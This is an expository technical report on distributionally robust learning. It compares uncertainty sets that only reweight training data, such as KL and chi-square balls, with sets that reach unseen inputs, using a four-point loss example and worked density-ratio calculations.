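# Choosing an uncertainty set for robust learning: sets that reweight training data and sets that reach unseen inputs

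## Background: training against a set of possible distributions

Distributionally robust learning trains a model to handle distribution shift, meaning any difference between the training distribution and the one at deployment. The person training the model specifies a set of distributions, called the uncertainty set, and looks for the model with the lowest expected loss on the worst distribution in that set. Machine learning adopted the method from operations research, where it is called distributionally robust optimization (DRO). The resulting guarantee on loss generally covers only the distributions in the set, so the main task is choosing that set.

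### The ordinary objective and the robust one

Training normally means minimising an average. Write ℓ(θ, z) for the loss of a model with parameters θ on a data point z, a number that is larger the worse the model does there. Given n training points, the standard procedure, empirical risk minimisation, solves

minimise over θ: (1/n) · [ℓ(θ, z₁) + … + ℓ(θ, zₙ)]

This is the expected loss under the empirical distribution, which puts probability 1/n on each training point and none anywhere else.

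We use one small example throughout. The training points are x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, each with weight 1/4. The model is fixed, so only the distribution can vary. Its loss at input x is x, which gives a mean loss of (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5 on the training points.

A low training average can mislead for two separate reasons. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, describe the "optimizer's curse": a decision tuned to one dataset often disappoints on a second, even when both come from the same distribution. The other reason is that the distribution itself may change before deployment. *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives both as motives for replacing the average with a worst case over an uncertainty set 𝒰:

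minimise over θ: maximum over Q in 𝒰 of E_Q[ℓ(θ, Z)]

Here E_Q is the expectation when the data point Z follows the distribution Q. (The inner maximum is strictly a supremum, because for some sets the expected loss approaches its worst value without reaching it.) For each candidate model, the inner step finds the worst-case distribution in 𝒰, which can differ between models. The expected loss under that distribution is the model's robust loss. The outer step picks the model with the lowest robust loss.

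The robust objective can change which model is chosen. Suppose 𝒰 holds just two distributions, the training sample and a second one with weight 1/2 on x = 4 and 1/6 on each other point. The example's model has mean loss 2.5 on the first and 3.0 on the second, so its robust loss is 3.0. Another model with loss 2.8 at every input has a robust loss of 2.8, so the robust objective would select it, even though ordinary training would select the example's model.

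How cautious the result is depends on the size of the uncertainty set. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, place the method between two older ones. If 𝒰 contains only the true distribution, the problem reduces to ordinary stochastic optimisation, and if it contains every distribution on some range of inputs, only the worst input matters. For the four-point model, if 𝒰 contains all distributions on the training points, the worst one puts all its weight on x = 4 and the robust loss is 4. If 𝒰 contains all distributions on the interval from 0 to 1000, the robust loss is 1000.

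DRO trains on the worst distribution in the set, but this pessimism is optional. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) presents DRO alongside its opposite, distributionally favourable optimisation, which trains on the best distribution in the set. This suits cases where the concern is that outliers have contaminated the training data and the true distribution gives lower loss than the sample. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that this optimistic version recovers many estimators from robust statistics.

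Most sets in current use are balls. A ball contains every distribution within a chosen distance, the radius, of a central distribution. The centre is usually the empirical distribution, as *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2026) remarks of data-driven problems, but it can also be a fitted normal distribution. At radius 0, a ball around the empirical distribution of the four training points contains only that distribution, so the robust loss equals the ordinary loss of 2.5. The meaning of a radius depends on how distance is measured, and two balls of radius 0.5 can have very different members if they use different distances.

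In this report, an uncertainty set is always a set of distributions. Many papers, including Kuhn and colleagues' survey, call this an "ambiguity set" and reserve "uncertainty set" for a set of parameter values, as in classical robust optimisation.

### From moments to balls

Herbert Scarf's *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* (1958) is usually considered the first paper on this approach. It considers a seller who must order stock before learning the demand and knows only its mean and variance. The uncertainty set contains every distribution with that mean and variance. For an order q, mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected unmet demand is at most [√(σ² + (μ − q)²) + (μ − q)]/2, a bound that *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) restates. With mean 50, variance 50 and an order of 50 units, the bound is about 3.5 units.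 Scarf also identified the two-point distribution that attains this worst case, as *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* (2018) recounts. In this example, demand is either about 42.9 or about 57.1, each with probability one half. Few sellers would expect demand to take only two values, and Wang, Glynn and Ye later criticized worst-case distributions of this sort as often unrealistic.

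Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so a moment set always includes some that ample data would rule out. According to Kuhn and colleagues, this led researchers to use neighbourhoods of a reference distribution, which shrink to that distribution alone as the radius falls to zero. In *Robust solutions of optimization problems affected by uncertain probabilities*, Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2013) defined these neighbourhoods with divergences, which average a function of the density ratio, and showed that they arise naturally as confidence sets for a vector of probabilities. Their sets only reweight outcomes to which the reference distribution already gives probability. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (journal version 2018) instead used the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another, so their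 sets include continuous distributions around a finite sample. Earlier methods for such problems relied on computationally demanding global optimisation, but Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn reduced many of the problems to finite convex programs, often linear ones. Rahimian and Mehrotra credit the name "distributionally robust optimization" to Delage and Ye, whose paper appeared in 2010, though the idea is older.

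### Four shifts

Suppose that the four-point model goes into use and the world has changed in one of four ways.

| Shift | Distribution at deployment | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 on each of x = 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 |
| A | 1/6 on each of x = 1, 2, 3, and 1/2 on x = 4 | 3.0 |
| B | 1/4 on each of x = 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 | 3.0 |
| C | 0.225 on each of x = 1, 2, 3, 4, and 0.1 on x = 10 | 3.25 |
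| D | 0.225 on each of x = 1, 2, 3, 4, and 0.1 on x = 1000 | 102.25 |

Shift A changes only the mix of inputs, as when a clinic starts to receive more of its hardest kind of patient. Shift B moves every input up by 0.5, as a small new offset in a sensor would. In shift C, one input in ten is of a kind absent from the training data and the other nine come from the old mix, so the mean loss is 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.25. Shift D has the same form as C, but the new point is a hundred times further out and might be either a real event or a units error.

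A and B have the same mean loss for this model, but not for every model. A model with loss 0 at the four training points and 5 everywhere else would have mean loss 0 under A and 5 under B. Equal losses for one model therefore do not show that training has prepared a model for B. To know that, we need to know that the set contains B or a distribution at least as bad for every candidate model.

### Support, absolute continuity and the density ratio

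The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs to which it gives nonzero probability. The sample's support is {1, 2, 3, 4}. Shift A has the same support, shifts C and D each add one point to it, and shift B's support shares no points with the sample's.

Some papers instead use the word for the range of values that the modeller declares possible. *Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization* (2026) confines the unknown distribution of its random vector to a bounded region given by linear inequalities before it introduces the N observed points. If we know that x never exceeds 20, we can rule out shift D before considering any distance, while C remains possible.

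Absolute continuity formalizes the idea that one distribution introduces nothing new relative to another. A distribution Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if every event with probability 0 under P also has probability 0 under Q. Shift A meets this condition relative to the sample, but C does not, because the event "x = 10" has probability 0 in the sample and 0.1 at deployment. The relation is not symmetric. A deployment distribution that simply dropped x = 1 would be absolutely continuous with respect to the sample, but the reverse would not hold.

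For a finite sample, absolute continuity means staying inside the support. For continuous distributions, the condition is stricter. A distribution that puts all its weight on x = 2.5 lies inside the support of a uniform distribution from 0 to 5, but it is not absolutely continuous with respect to that distribution, because it gives probability 1 to a point that has probability 0 under the uniform distribution.

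The density ratio at a point is its probability at deployment divided by its probability in training. Under A, the ratio is (1/6)/(1/4) = 2/3 at x = 1, 2 and 3, and (1/2)/(1/4) = 2 at x = 4. The ratio is infinite at any point that has zero probability in training but positive probability at deployment.

When Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, we can compute the average loss under Q from the training data by multiplying each training loss by its ratio and averaging the results. For A this gives (2/3 · 1 + 2/3 · 2 + 2/3 · 3 + 2 · 4)/4 = 3.0, the figure in the table. The ratios average 1 over the training points.

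Under C the ratio is 0.9 at each training point, so the average is 0.9, and the other 0.1 of the probability is on unseen inputs. The same reweighting recovers only 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25 of the loss. Shift D has the same ratios, 0.9 at the four training points and infinity at the new one, so reweighting again gives 2.25. The density ratio therefore cannot distinguish a new input at 10 from one at 1000, although the two shifts differ in mean loss by 99. Distinguishing them requires a measure of distance between inputs.

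### The population and the sample

So far, "training distribution" has meant the four observed points. Those points are a sample from a population distribution, and confusing the sample with the population leads to many mistakes in arguments about support.

Suppose the population is uniform between 0.5 and 4.5, and shift B moves it to the interval from 1 to 5. The density ratio relative to the old population is 1 between 1 and 4.5, and infinite only above 4.5, where 12.5% of the deployment probability now lies. However, all of the probability under B is on points that are not in the sample. If the population were normal, with positive density at every real number, a shift of 0.5 would leave the ratio finite everywhere. The same shift can therefore keep deployment within the support of the training population but not within that of the sample.

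A larger sample from the uniform population would narrow this gap by filling in the range from 1 to 4.5, but it would never contain an input above 4.5.

An uncertainty set centred on the sample includes only distributions on the observed points unless its distance allows probability to move elsewhere. Kullback-Leibler divergence, one of the divergences that Ben-Tal and colleagues used, does not allow this. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note that if the population has a density, a Kullback-Leibler ball around the sample contains the population with probability 0, whatever the ball's radius. Every distribution in the ball puts all its probability on the finite set of observed points, whereas a distribution with a density puts none there. A Wasserstein ball of suitable radius can contain the population.

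Divergence balls can still help with sampling error. Kuhn and colleagues review results showing that, for large samples, the worst-case loss over certain divergence balls gives a valid upper confidence bound on the population loss. This bound applies only to the population that produced the data, so it does not cover inputs that appear only after deployment.

### What else comes with a set

For each kind of set, we therefore ask whether the set can contain a feared shift such as A, B, C or D at some radius, and what else it must contain at that radius.

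Uncertainty sets can be divided by whether they reach unseen inputs. Every distribution in a support-preserving set stays within the support of the set's centre, so a set centred on the training sample can contain only reweightings of that sample. A support-expanding set also includes distributions that give probability to unseen inputs. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) argues that keeping to the centre's support limits robustness when the support shifts, while Wasserstein sets can include many distributions inconsistent with the centre and make the model overly conservative. *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* adds that a single Wasserstein ball may allow too much variation in the region of interest, because the same budget also has to cover differences far from that region.

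The robust loss is a maximum over the set, so a single unwanted distribution can determine it. Suppose an engineer fears shift C and picks a set large enough to contain it. If the set also contains D, the robust loss of the four-point model is at least 102.25, compared with a loss of 3.25 under C. Training will then favour models that do well at x = 1000, even if they do somewhat worse at the inputs where nine-tenths of the data lie.

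## State the feared shift and compare it with the training support

A worry about deployment usually begins as a sentence, such as "the new hospital will send older patients". To check whether an uncertainty set contains the shift, one has to rewrite that sentence as a distribution. For labelled data this is a joint distribution p(x, y) over an input x and its label y, which factors in two ways:

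p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

A usable statement of the feared shift specifies which factor of p(x, y) changes, by how much, and which factor stays fixed. For example, "Patients over 80 will rise from 5% to 20% of admissions, and the risk at each age will stay the same" describes a change of known size in p(x), with p(y | x) fixed.

### Six kinds of shift and their density ratios

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) uses the standard names for changes in one factor: covariate shift for p(x), label shift for p(y) and concept shift for p(y | x). It also describes a population as a mixture of domains, such as schools or regions, so a shift can change the share of each domain and nothing else. The table lists small perturbations and new kinds of input separately from other changes in p(x) because both can produce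 inputs outside the training support.

| Shift | Example | Ratio to the training population | Ratio to the training sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed group proportions | Rural patients rise from 20% to 50% of a clinic's intake; each group stays the same | Finite: between 0.625 and 2.5 | Finite if the sample includes both groups |
| Changed label frequencies | A disease rises from 10% to 30% of patients; its symptoms stay the same | Finite: 3 for the ill, 0.78 for the healthy | Finite if the sample includes both labels |
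| Changed input frequencies | Patients over 80 rise from 5% to 20%; risk at each age stays the same | Finite: 4 above 80, 0.84 below | Finite if the sample includes patients over 80 |
| Small perturbations of inputs | A worn sensor adds 0.5 to every reading | Finite or infinite, depending on the population | Infinite, unless a moved point lands on another observed one |
| Inputs of a new kind | Children arrive at a clinic whose model learned from adults | Infinite for children | Infinite for children |
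| Changed relation between inputs and labels | A new treatment cuts deaths among patients with the same record from 20% to 10% | Finite: 0.5 for deaths, 1.125 for survivors | Infinite for any pair of record and outcome that the sample lacks |

The last column applies each change to the observed points, as the four-point example did. Fresh draws of continuous inputs almost never match an observed point, even without a shift. For the first three shifts, a reweighted sample can still represent deployment because its average loss approaches the deployment loss as the sample grows.

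A perturbation too small to notice can still move inputs outside the support of the training population. Pixel values in a typical image file are whole numbers from 0 to 255. If a new processing step adds 0.4 to each value, every deployment image has probability 0 under the training distribution, although the images look the same.

A changed relation between input and label has a finite ratio only where training already allowed both the old and the new label. If every training photo of a certain mushroom carries the label "edible", relabelling it "poisonous" creates a pair with an infinite ratio. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that p(y | x) is arbitrary wherever training gives x no probability, so an input absent from training has no old relation to compare with a new one.

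Conversely, a group missing from training may still have inputs that appear there. If the training data includes no rural patients, but their records are like those of the urban patients it does include, the ratio for those records is finite. Rural patients' outcomes may still differ for the same records, which would be a change in p(y | x).

Gardner and colleagues say that almost all real shifts are an unknown mixture of covariate, label and concept shift. Describing a feared shift may therefore take several statements, such as "up to 10% of patients will be children, and among the adults the share over 80 may double".

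### Four ways the supports can relate

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, distinguish four cases, with supports that consist of pairs (x, y). Suppose that a model learns from images of the handwritten digits 0 to 3:

- Equal supports: deployment also has the digits 0 to 3, perhaps in other proportions.
- Wider training support: deployment has only 0 and 1.
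- Wider deployment support: deployment has all ten digits.
- Partial overlap: deployment has the digits 2 to 9.

Importance weighting is the usual name for the reweighting by density ratios that recovered the loss under shift A. In expectation, the training density cancels:

Σ over the training support of p_train · (p_deploy / p_train) · ℓ = Σ over the training support of p_deploy · ℓ

(For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum.) If the supports are equal or the training support is wider, the right-hand side covers everything that can happen at deployment, so it equals the deployment loss. Training points outside the deployment support get a ratio of 0 and drop out. If the deployment support is wider or the two overlap only partially, the sum omits the part of the deployment support that training doesn't cover. Fang and colleagues prove that, if the loss is always positive, the weighted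 loss is then lower than the deployment loss for every model. This is why reweighting gave 2.25 instead of 3.25 for shift C.

An objective that is too low can still select a good model if the learned rule happens to hold on the unseen inputs. Fang and colleagues show this with points in a grid of four squares. Training covers the two squares on the left, with red points at the top and blue at the bottom, and deployment covers all four. In one version, the right-hand squares have the same colours as their neighbours, and importance weighting works very well. In the other, the colours on the right are reversed, and accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing. The 200 training points come from the same distribution in both versions, so they can't be used to tell which version applies.

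Finite ratios do not guarantee good results either. Suppose that training inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and deployment doubles the standard deviation. The supports are equal and the ratio is finite everywhere, but it reaches about 200 at x = 4. About 4.6% of deployment inputs lie at least that far from 0, whereas a training sample of 1,000 will usually contain none. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, call this condition thin overlap, meaning that the ratio exists but has no upper limit. In this example even its mean square is infinite, so an estimate from weighted data can be very unstable. *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes truncating the weights to reduce the variance. Truncation also biases the estimate, because it reduces the weight on inputs that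 are rare in training but more common in deployment.

### Generalized importance weighting

Fang and colleagues extend importance weighting to all four cases by treating the seen and unseen parts of deployment separately. Let α be the share of deployment probability that lies in the training support. The objective is

α · E_train[w · ℓ] + (1 − α) · E_unseen[ℓ]

where w is the density of the seen part, rescaled to total 1, divided by the training density. (The paper's formula prints the unscaled ratio, which would count α twice, but its algorithm estimates the rescaled one.) For shift C, α is 0.9 and w is 1 at each training point, so the objective equals the true loss of 3.25.

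The method needs a large training set and a small labelled validation set from the deployment distribution. It proceeds as follows:

1. Train a network briefly on the training data and use one of its hidden layers to turn each input into a list of features.
2. Fit a one-class support vector machine to the training features. This algorithm learns a boundary around a single set of points, without counterexamples, and gives every new point a score.
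3. Score the validation inputs. Those above a threshold count as seen and the rest as unseen. The seen share is the estimate of α.
4. Estimate the weights w by matching the training data to the seen validation data.
5. Train on the weighted training loss plus the ordinary loss on the unseen validation data.

The main experiments used three image collections. For MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, the task was to tell odd digits from even ones after training on 0 to 3, with only two validation images per deployment digit. Color-MNIST had red digits in training and red, green and blue ones at deployment. CIFAR-20 had 20 broad categories of five classes each, and training included two classes from each category. The table gives mean accuracy in percent over five trials.

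| Deployment data | Validation data only | Pretraining, then validation data | Importance weighting | Contrastive alignment | Generalized weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 0–9 | 78.9 | 88.3 | 80.5 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| MNIST, digits 2–9 | 79.9 | 86.3 | 75.1 | 88.8 | 90.9 |
| Color-MNIST | 31.2 | 80.4 | 39.5 | 80.1 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR-20 | 28.6 | 42.8 | 55.8 | 60.9 | 59.7 |

Dynamic importance weighting, a version of ordinary importance weighting for deep networks, failed badly on Color-MNIST, where reweighting red digits cannot produce green ones. The generalized method performed best on every dataset tested except CIFAR-20, where contrastive alignment did slightly better. Contrastive alignment pulls together the features of same-class examples from training and deployment.

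The method is sensitive to how the validation data are split into seen and unseen parts. For MNIST, the split correctly put 8 of 20 validation images in the seen part. In a version with 20% wrong training labels, Fang and colleagues deliberately moved half of the unseen images to the seen part, and accuracy fell from 94.6% to 89.0%. Moving half of the seen images to the unseen part lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, so it seems safer to treat an input as unseen when in doubt. The split is also based only on inputs, so it will treat a familiar input with a reversed label as seen.

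Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs enough validation data and that the data must come from exactly the deployment distribution. The method also uses the unseen examples for both training and validation, which can make results on the unseen part look too good. It therefore helps people who already have labelled examples of the new inputs. Anyone without such examples needs another safeguard, such as a support-expanding set.

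### Checks of overlap and how they mislead

Unlabelled deployment inputs are often available before labels are, and a common way to roughly check their overlap with the training inputs is to train a classifier to tell the two apart. If its accuracy on held-out data is no better than chance, it has not detected a difference between the two samples. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) used such a classifier on CIFAR-10-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs, and found that more severely corrupted images were generally easier to tell from clean ones.

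However, accuracy near chance does not rule out unseen inputs. Under shift C, with equal sample sizes, the best possible classifier is right only 55% of the time, because nine-tenths of the deployment inputs look like training inputs. Shift D gives the same 55%. High accuracy can also be a false alarm. A new camera may stamp its own serial number on each file, which makes the files easy to separate but has no bearing on the label. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that a shift in such an irrelevant feature changes the weights and can raise the variance of the weighted loss, while the relation to be learned stays the same.

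Such a classifier is also unreliable where neither sample has data. *Local Support Learning* (Ben-Kish, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one group spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and another over the interval from 2 to 3. Any cut-off between 1 and 2 separates them perfectly, but it also assigns every input from −10 to 0 to the first group. Even a point with a moderate estimated probability of belonging to either group can lie outside the support of the whole population, according to *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (2019).

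With equal sample sizes, the classifier's output converts to a density ratio of p̂ / (1 − p̂), where p̂(x) is the estimated probability that x comes from deployment. When p̂ is near 1, small errors in it cause large errors in the ratio. If the true probability is 0.99 and the estimate is 0.9999, the classifier is off by less than 0.01, but the estimated ratio is 9,999 instead of 99. *KMM-CP* (2026) uses this effect to prove that a small classification error does not bound the error in the weights. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) describes a related "density-chasm" problem. When two distributions are far apart, a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate and still give a poor ratio. In one test, the estimate was far off even with 10,000 samples and a one-parameter model of the correct form. The problem appeared once the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here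 the average logarithm of the density ratio, exceeded about 20.

Other checks measure how uneven the estimated weights are. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) uses the design effect, the factor by which uneven weights inflate the variance of an average. The design effect can miss unseen inputs completely. Under shift C the weights are all equal, so it takes its ideal value of 1. The unseen inputs affect only the average weight, which is 0.9 instead of 1, and software that rescales weights to average 1 removes that difference. Ratios should therefore be computed on the deployment inputs too. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) recommends plotting the log ratios of both samples side by side, since they become extreme where the two share little support.

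Nearest-neighbour checks use distance directly. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) draw a ball around each reference point that reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour, and count a new point as covered if it falls in any ball. They prove, under mild conditions, that the covered share of new points tends to the share inside the reference support as the reference sample grows. In small samples, a single outlier can make the check unreliable. If the training points were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1000, the ball around 1000 would reach back to 4 and cover x = 10.

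The result also depends on how distance is measured. Ganguly and colleagues tried to separate 2,000 toxic texts from 10,000 safe ones by their distance from the safe texts' centre. A toxic text was further out than a safe one 73% of the time under ordinary distance and 94% of the time under Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread and correlation of the features.

Summaries over a whole sample can hide a small group. Stone (2026), in *PTED*, tests containment by adding up each new point's distances to the reference sample and ranking that total among the reference points' own totals. He warns that many well-contained points can mask a few extreme outliers, so he provides a plot of the individual ranks. A point in an empty gap between two clusters can also pass, because its total distance is no larger than that of the points in the clusters. *AnyGoal* (2026) checks whether each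 factor stays within its observed range, and notes that familiar factors can still occur in new combinations. For example, a hospital's training data may include patients over 80 and patients on a certain drug, but no patients over 80 who take that drug.

### Why overlap weakens in high dimensions

Small differences accumulate over many features. Suppose each feature is normal and independent of the others, and deployment moves its mean by half a standard deviation. With one feature, the best classifier can tell whether an input came from training or deployment 60% of the time. With 100 features, it succeeds 99.4% of the time. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.125 per feature, so with more than 160 features the total exceeds 20, the level at which Rhodes and colleagues saw ratio estimates fail.

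The weights deteriorate even faster as features are added. The mean squared density ratio is about 1.28 for one feature, and these values multiply across independent features, reaching about 7 × 10¹⁰ for 100 features. By the usual rule for effective sample size, some 70 billion weighted training points would be equivalent to about one direct draw from deployment. Chen and colleagues derive the same multiplication for sequences with independent steps. A mean squared ratio of 1.1 per step grows to about 117 over 50 steps. If training could never produce one of the steps, the whole sequence has no finite ratio.

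D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, studied this problem for comparisons of treated and untreated people. Their results also apply when training and deployment data replace the two groups. They examine strict overlap, which requires the probability of belonging to either group, given all the features, to lie between η and 1 − η. With groups of equal size and η = 0.1, the density ratio must stay between 1/9 and 9.

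This requirement limits the total difference between the groups, however many features there are. For independent features with standard deviation 1, the average gap between the group means is at most 2.67/√p, where p is the number of features. That is 0.27 for 100 features and 0.027 for 10,000. Strict overlap also limits every classifier's accuracy to at most 1 − η, so reliably high accuracy on held-out data is evidence of weak overlap.

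Dropping the inputs without overlap may leave little data. D'Amour and colleagues show that the share kept is at most the error rate of the best classifier divided by the desired η. In the example with 100 features, requiring η = 0.1 would leave at most 6% of the data.

Adding features does not always reduce overlap. If the groups differ only through a few features, or through a summary of them, strict overlap in that summary guarantees strict overlap in the full feature set. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* applies a similar idea to prediction by estimating weights on a learned representation with fewer dimensions. This preserves the deployment loss only if the representation keeps everything in the input that helps to predict the label, and we cannot confirm this from the training data for inputs they do not contain.

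## Check what a divergence ball contains

A divergence ball limits the average deviation of the density ratios from 1, as measured by a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0. Some choices of φ exclude every shift to unseen inputs, whatever the radius. Others allow a limited share of the probability to fall on unseen inputs, without restricting which ones.

### The general definition and the recession slope

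Let P be the centre, with probability pᵢ at point i, and let Q be another distribution, with probability qᵢ there. If Q stays within the support of P, its φ-divergence from P is

D(Q, P) = Σ pᵢ · φ(qᵢ / pᵢ)

This formula breaks down at a point with pᵢ = 0 and qᵢ > 0, where the ratio is infinite. To extend it, give the point a tiny probability ε under P and write t for qᵢ/ε. The point then contributes

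ε · φ(qᵢ / ε) = qᵢ · φ(t)/t

As ε shrinks to 0, t grows without bound, so the contribution tends to qᵢ times the limit of φ(t)/t. That limit, the recession slope, is how much the divergence increases per unit of probability placed on unseen inputs.

Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory*, prove a decomposition lemma that splits the divergence into a seen and an unseen part:

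D(Q, P) = Σ over the support of P of pᵢ · φ(qᵢ / pᵢ) + (recession slope) · (unseen probability under Q)

For continuous distributions, an integral replaces the sum. If Q's unseen probability is 0, the last term is 0 even when the slope is infinite. Under shift C, the ratio is 0.9 at each training point and the unseen probability is 0.1, so the divergence is φ(0.9) + 0.1 · slope.

| Divergence | φ(t) | φ(t)/t for t > 1 | Recession slope |
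|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler (KL) | t ln t − t + 1 | ln t − 1 + 1/t | Infinite |
| Pearson chi-square | (t − 1)² | t − 2 + 1/t | Infinite |
| Total variation | ½ · abs(t − 1) | ½ · (1 − 1/t) | ½ |
| Reverse KL | t − 1 − ln t | 1 − 1/t − (ln t)/t | 1 |
| Hellinger | (√t − 1)² | (1 − 1/√t)² | 1 |
| Neyman chi-square | (t − 1)²/t | (1 − 1/t)² | 1 |

Reverse KL is the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped, and Neyman chi-square is Pearson chi-square with the same swap. Many papers call reverse KL "Burg entropy" or "likelihood divergence".

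Computing the slope is safer than looking it up. Blanchet and colleagues print a table that lists an infinite slope for (t − 1)²/t, although the limit is 1. For the Cressie-Read divergences, a family indexed by a number β, one table by Kuhn and colleagues correctly gives the slope as 1/(1 − β) when β is between 0 and 1, but another gives it as 1. Names can also be ambiguous, since "chi-square" can mean Pearson's version or Neyman's.

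The size of a finite slope depends partly on how one writes φ. Adding a multiple of t − 1 to φ changes the slope but not the divergence between any two probability distributions. For example, φ(t) = −ln t has slope 0 and also defines reverse KL. For unseen inputs, the distinction to check is whether the slope is finite or infinite, which such a change cannot affect.

### An infinite slope keeps every member on the support

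Suppose that Q gives unseen inputs a total probability m > 0. The ratios on the support of P then average 1 − m. Because φ is convex, the average of φ over these ratios is at least φ of their average (Jensen's inequality). The divergence is therefore at least

φ(1 − m) + slope · m

If the slope is infinite, any m > 0 makes this bound infinite, which exceeds any radius. The slope is infinite for KL and Pearson chi-square, so every distribution in either ball has m = 0. Around a training sample, both balls therefore contain only reweightings of the observed points.

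Shift A is such a reweighting, and its ratios of 2/3 and 2 give:

KL: 3 · (1/6) · ln(2/3) + (1/2) · ln 2 = 0.144

Pearson chi-square: [3 · (1/3)² + 1²]/4 = 0.333

A ball with at least that radius contains shift A. Shifts B, C and D have infinite KL and chi-square divergence, so no ball of finite radius contains them.

Removing an observed point produces a comparatively small divergence. A distribution that drops x = 1 and puts 1/3 on each of the other three points has a KL divergence of ln(4/3), about 0.288.

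### The worst-case distribution in a KL ball

To find the robust loss, we look for the weights qᵢ that maximise Σ qᵢℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the loss at training point i. The weights must add up to 1 and have a KL divergence of at most r from the sample. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for the radius and μ for the total, the condition for a maximum is

ℓᵢ − λ · [ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) + 1] − μ = 0

Solving for qᵢ gives weights proportional to pᵢ · exp(ℓᵢ/λ). These weights stay close to pᵢ when λ is large and concentrate on the points with the highest losses as λ shrinks. The table shows this for the four-point model.

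| λ | Weights on x = 1, 2, 3, 4 | KL radius | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tilt (λ infinite) | 0.250, 0.250, 0.250, 0.250 | 0 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0.102, 0.167, 0.276, 0.455 | 0.141 | 3.08 |
| 1 | 0.032, 0.087, 0.237, 0.644 | 0.439 | 3.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.002, 0.016, 0.117, 0.865 | 0.931 | 3.84 |
| Limit as λ falls to 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1.386 | 4.00 |

One can also get the robust loss without the weights, from the dual problem that Kuhn and colleagues derive for divergence balls. For KL it reduces to a minimum over one number:

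robust loss = minimum over λ > 0 of λ · r + λ · ln[average of exp(ℓᵢ/λ)]

A KL ball of radius 0.144 is just large enough to contain shift A. The robust loss at that radius is about 3.09, slightly above the model's loss of 3.0 under A, because the ball also contains a somewhat worse reweighting.

With the Pearson chi-square divergence, the weights rise linearly with the loss. As long as no weight would fall below 0, the robust loss is the mean loss plus √(r · variance of the losses), which is why Kuhn and colleagues describe this ball as closely related to a penalty on variance. The four losses have variance 1.25, so the radius of 0.333 that admits A gives a robust loss of 2.5 + √(0.333 · 1.25), or 3.15. Beyond a radius of about 0.56, the weight on x = 1 is 0.

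A KL ball around a fitted normal distribution can reach unseen inputs. For the four points, that normal has mean 2.5 and variance 1.25. Moving its mean by 0.5 gives a KL divergence of 0.5²/(2 · 1.25) = 0.1, so a ball of radius 0.1 contains a smooth version of shift B. This shifted normal is also the worst-case distribution for this model, since exponential weights move the mean of a normal distribution without changing its variance. The ball still excludes C, because the fitted normal assigns probability 0 to the single input x = 10. With a fitted centre, the assumed shape also has to be roughly right, and training needs a label for every generated input.

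### The ceiling at the highest training loss

A KL or Pearson chi-square ball around the sample contains only reweightings of the sample, so its robust loss is a weighted average of the training losses and cannot exceed the highest one, which is 4 in the example. The robust loss reaches this limit at a KL radius of ln 4, or 1.386, where the ball first contains the distribution with all its weight on x = 4, and at a chi-square radius of 3. For a sample of n points with a single highest loss, it reaches the limit at a KL radius of ln n, about 6.9 for 1,000 points.

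A model's robust loss can be at least as high as its mean loss under a feared shift by coincidence. At a KL radius of about 0.24, the ball excludes shift C, but the example's model has a robust loss of 3.25, equal to its mean loss under C. At the same radius, the earlier model with loss 0 at the training points and 5 everywhere else has a robust loss of 0 but a mean loss of 0.5 under C.

The robust loss for that model is 0 at every radius, because the loss under every distribution in the ball is a weighted average of four zeros. More generally, any model with zero loss on all the training points gets the best possible score under a KL or Pearson chi-square ball around the sample, whatever the model does on other inputs.

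### Reweighting in models that fit all the data

Large neural networks can often fit every training point, usually with many different parameter settings. The robust objective is 0 for all of these settings, so it gives no basis for choosing among them. The setting a network reaches then depends on the training algorithm, and the weights on the training points might still affect it during training.

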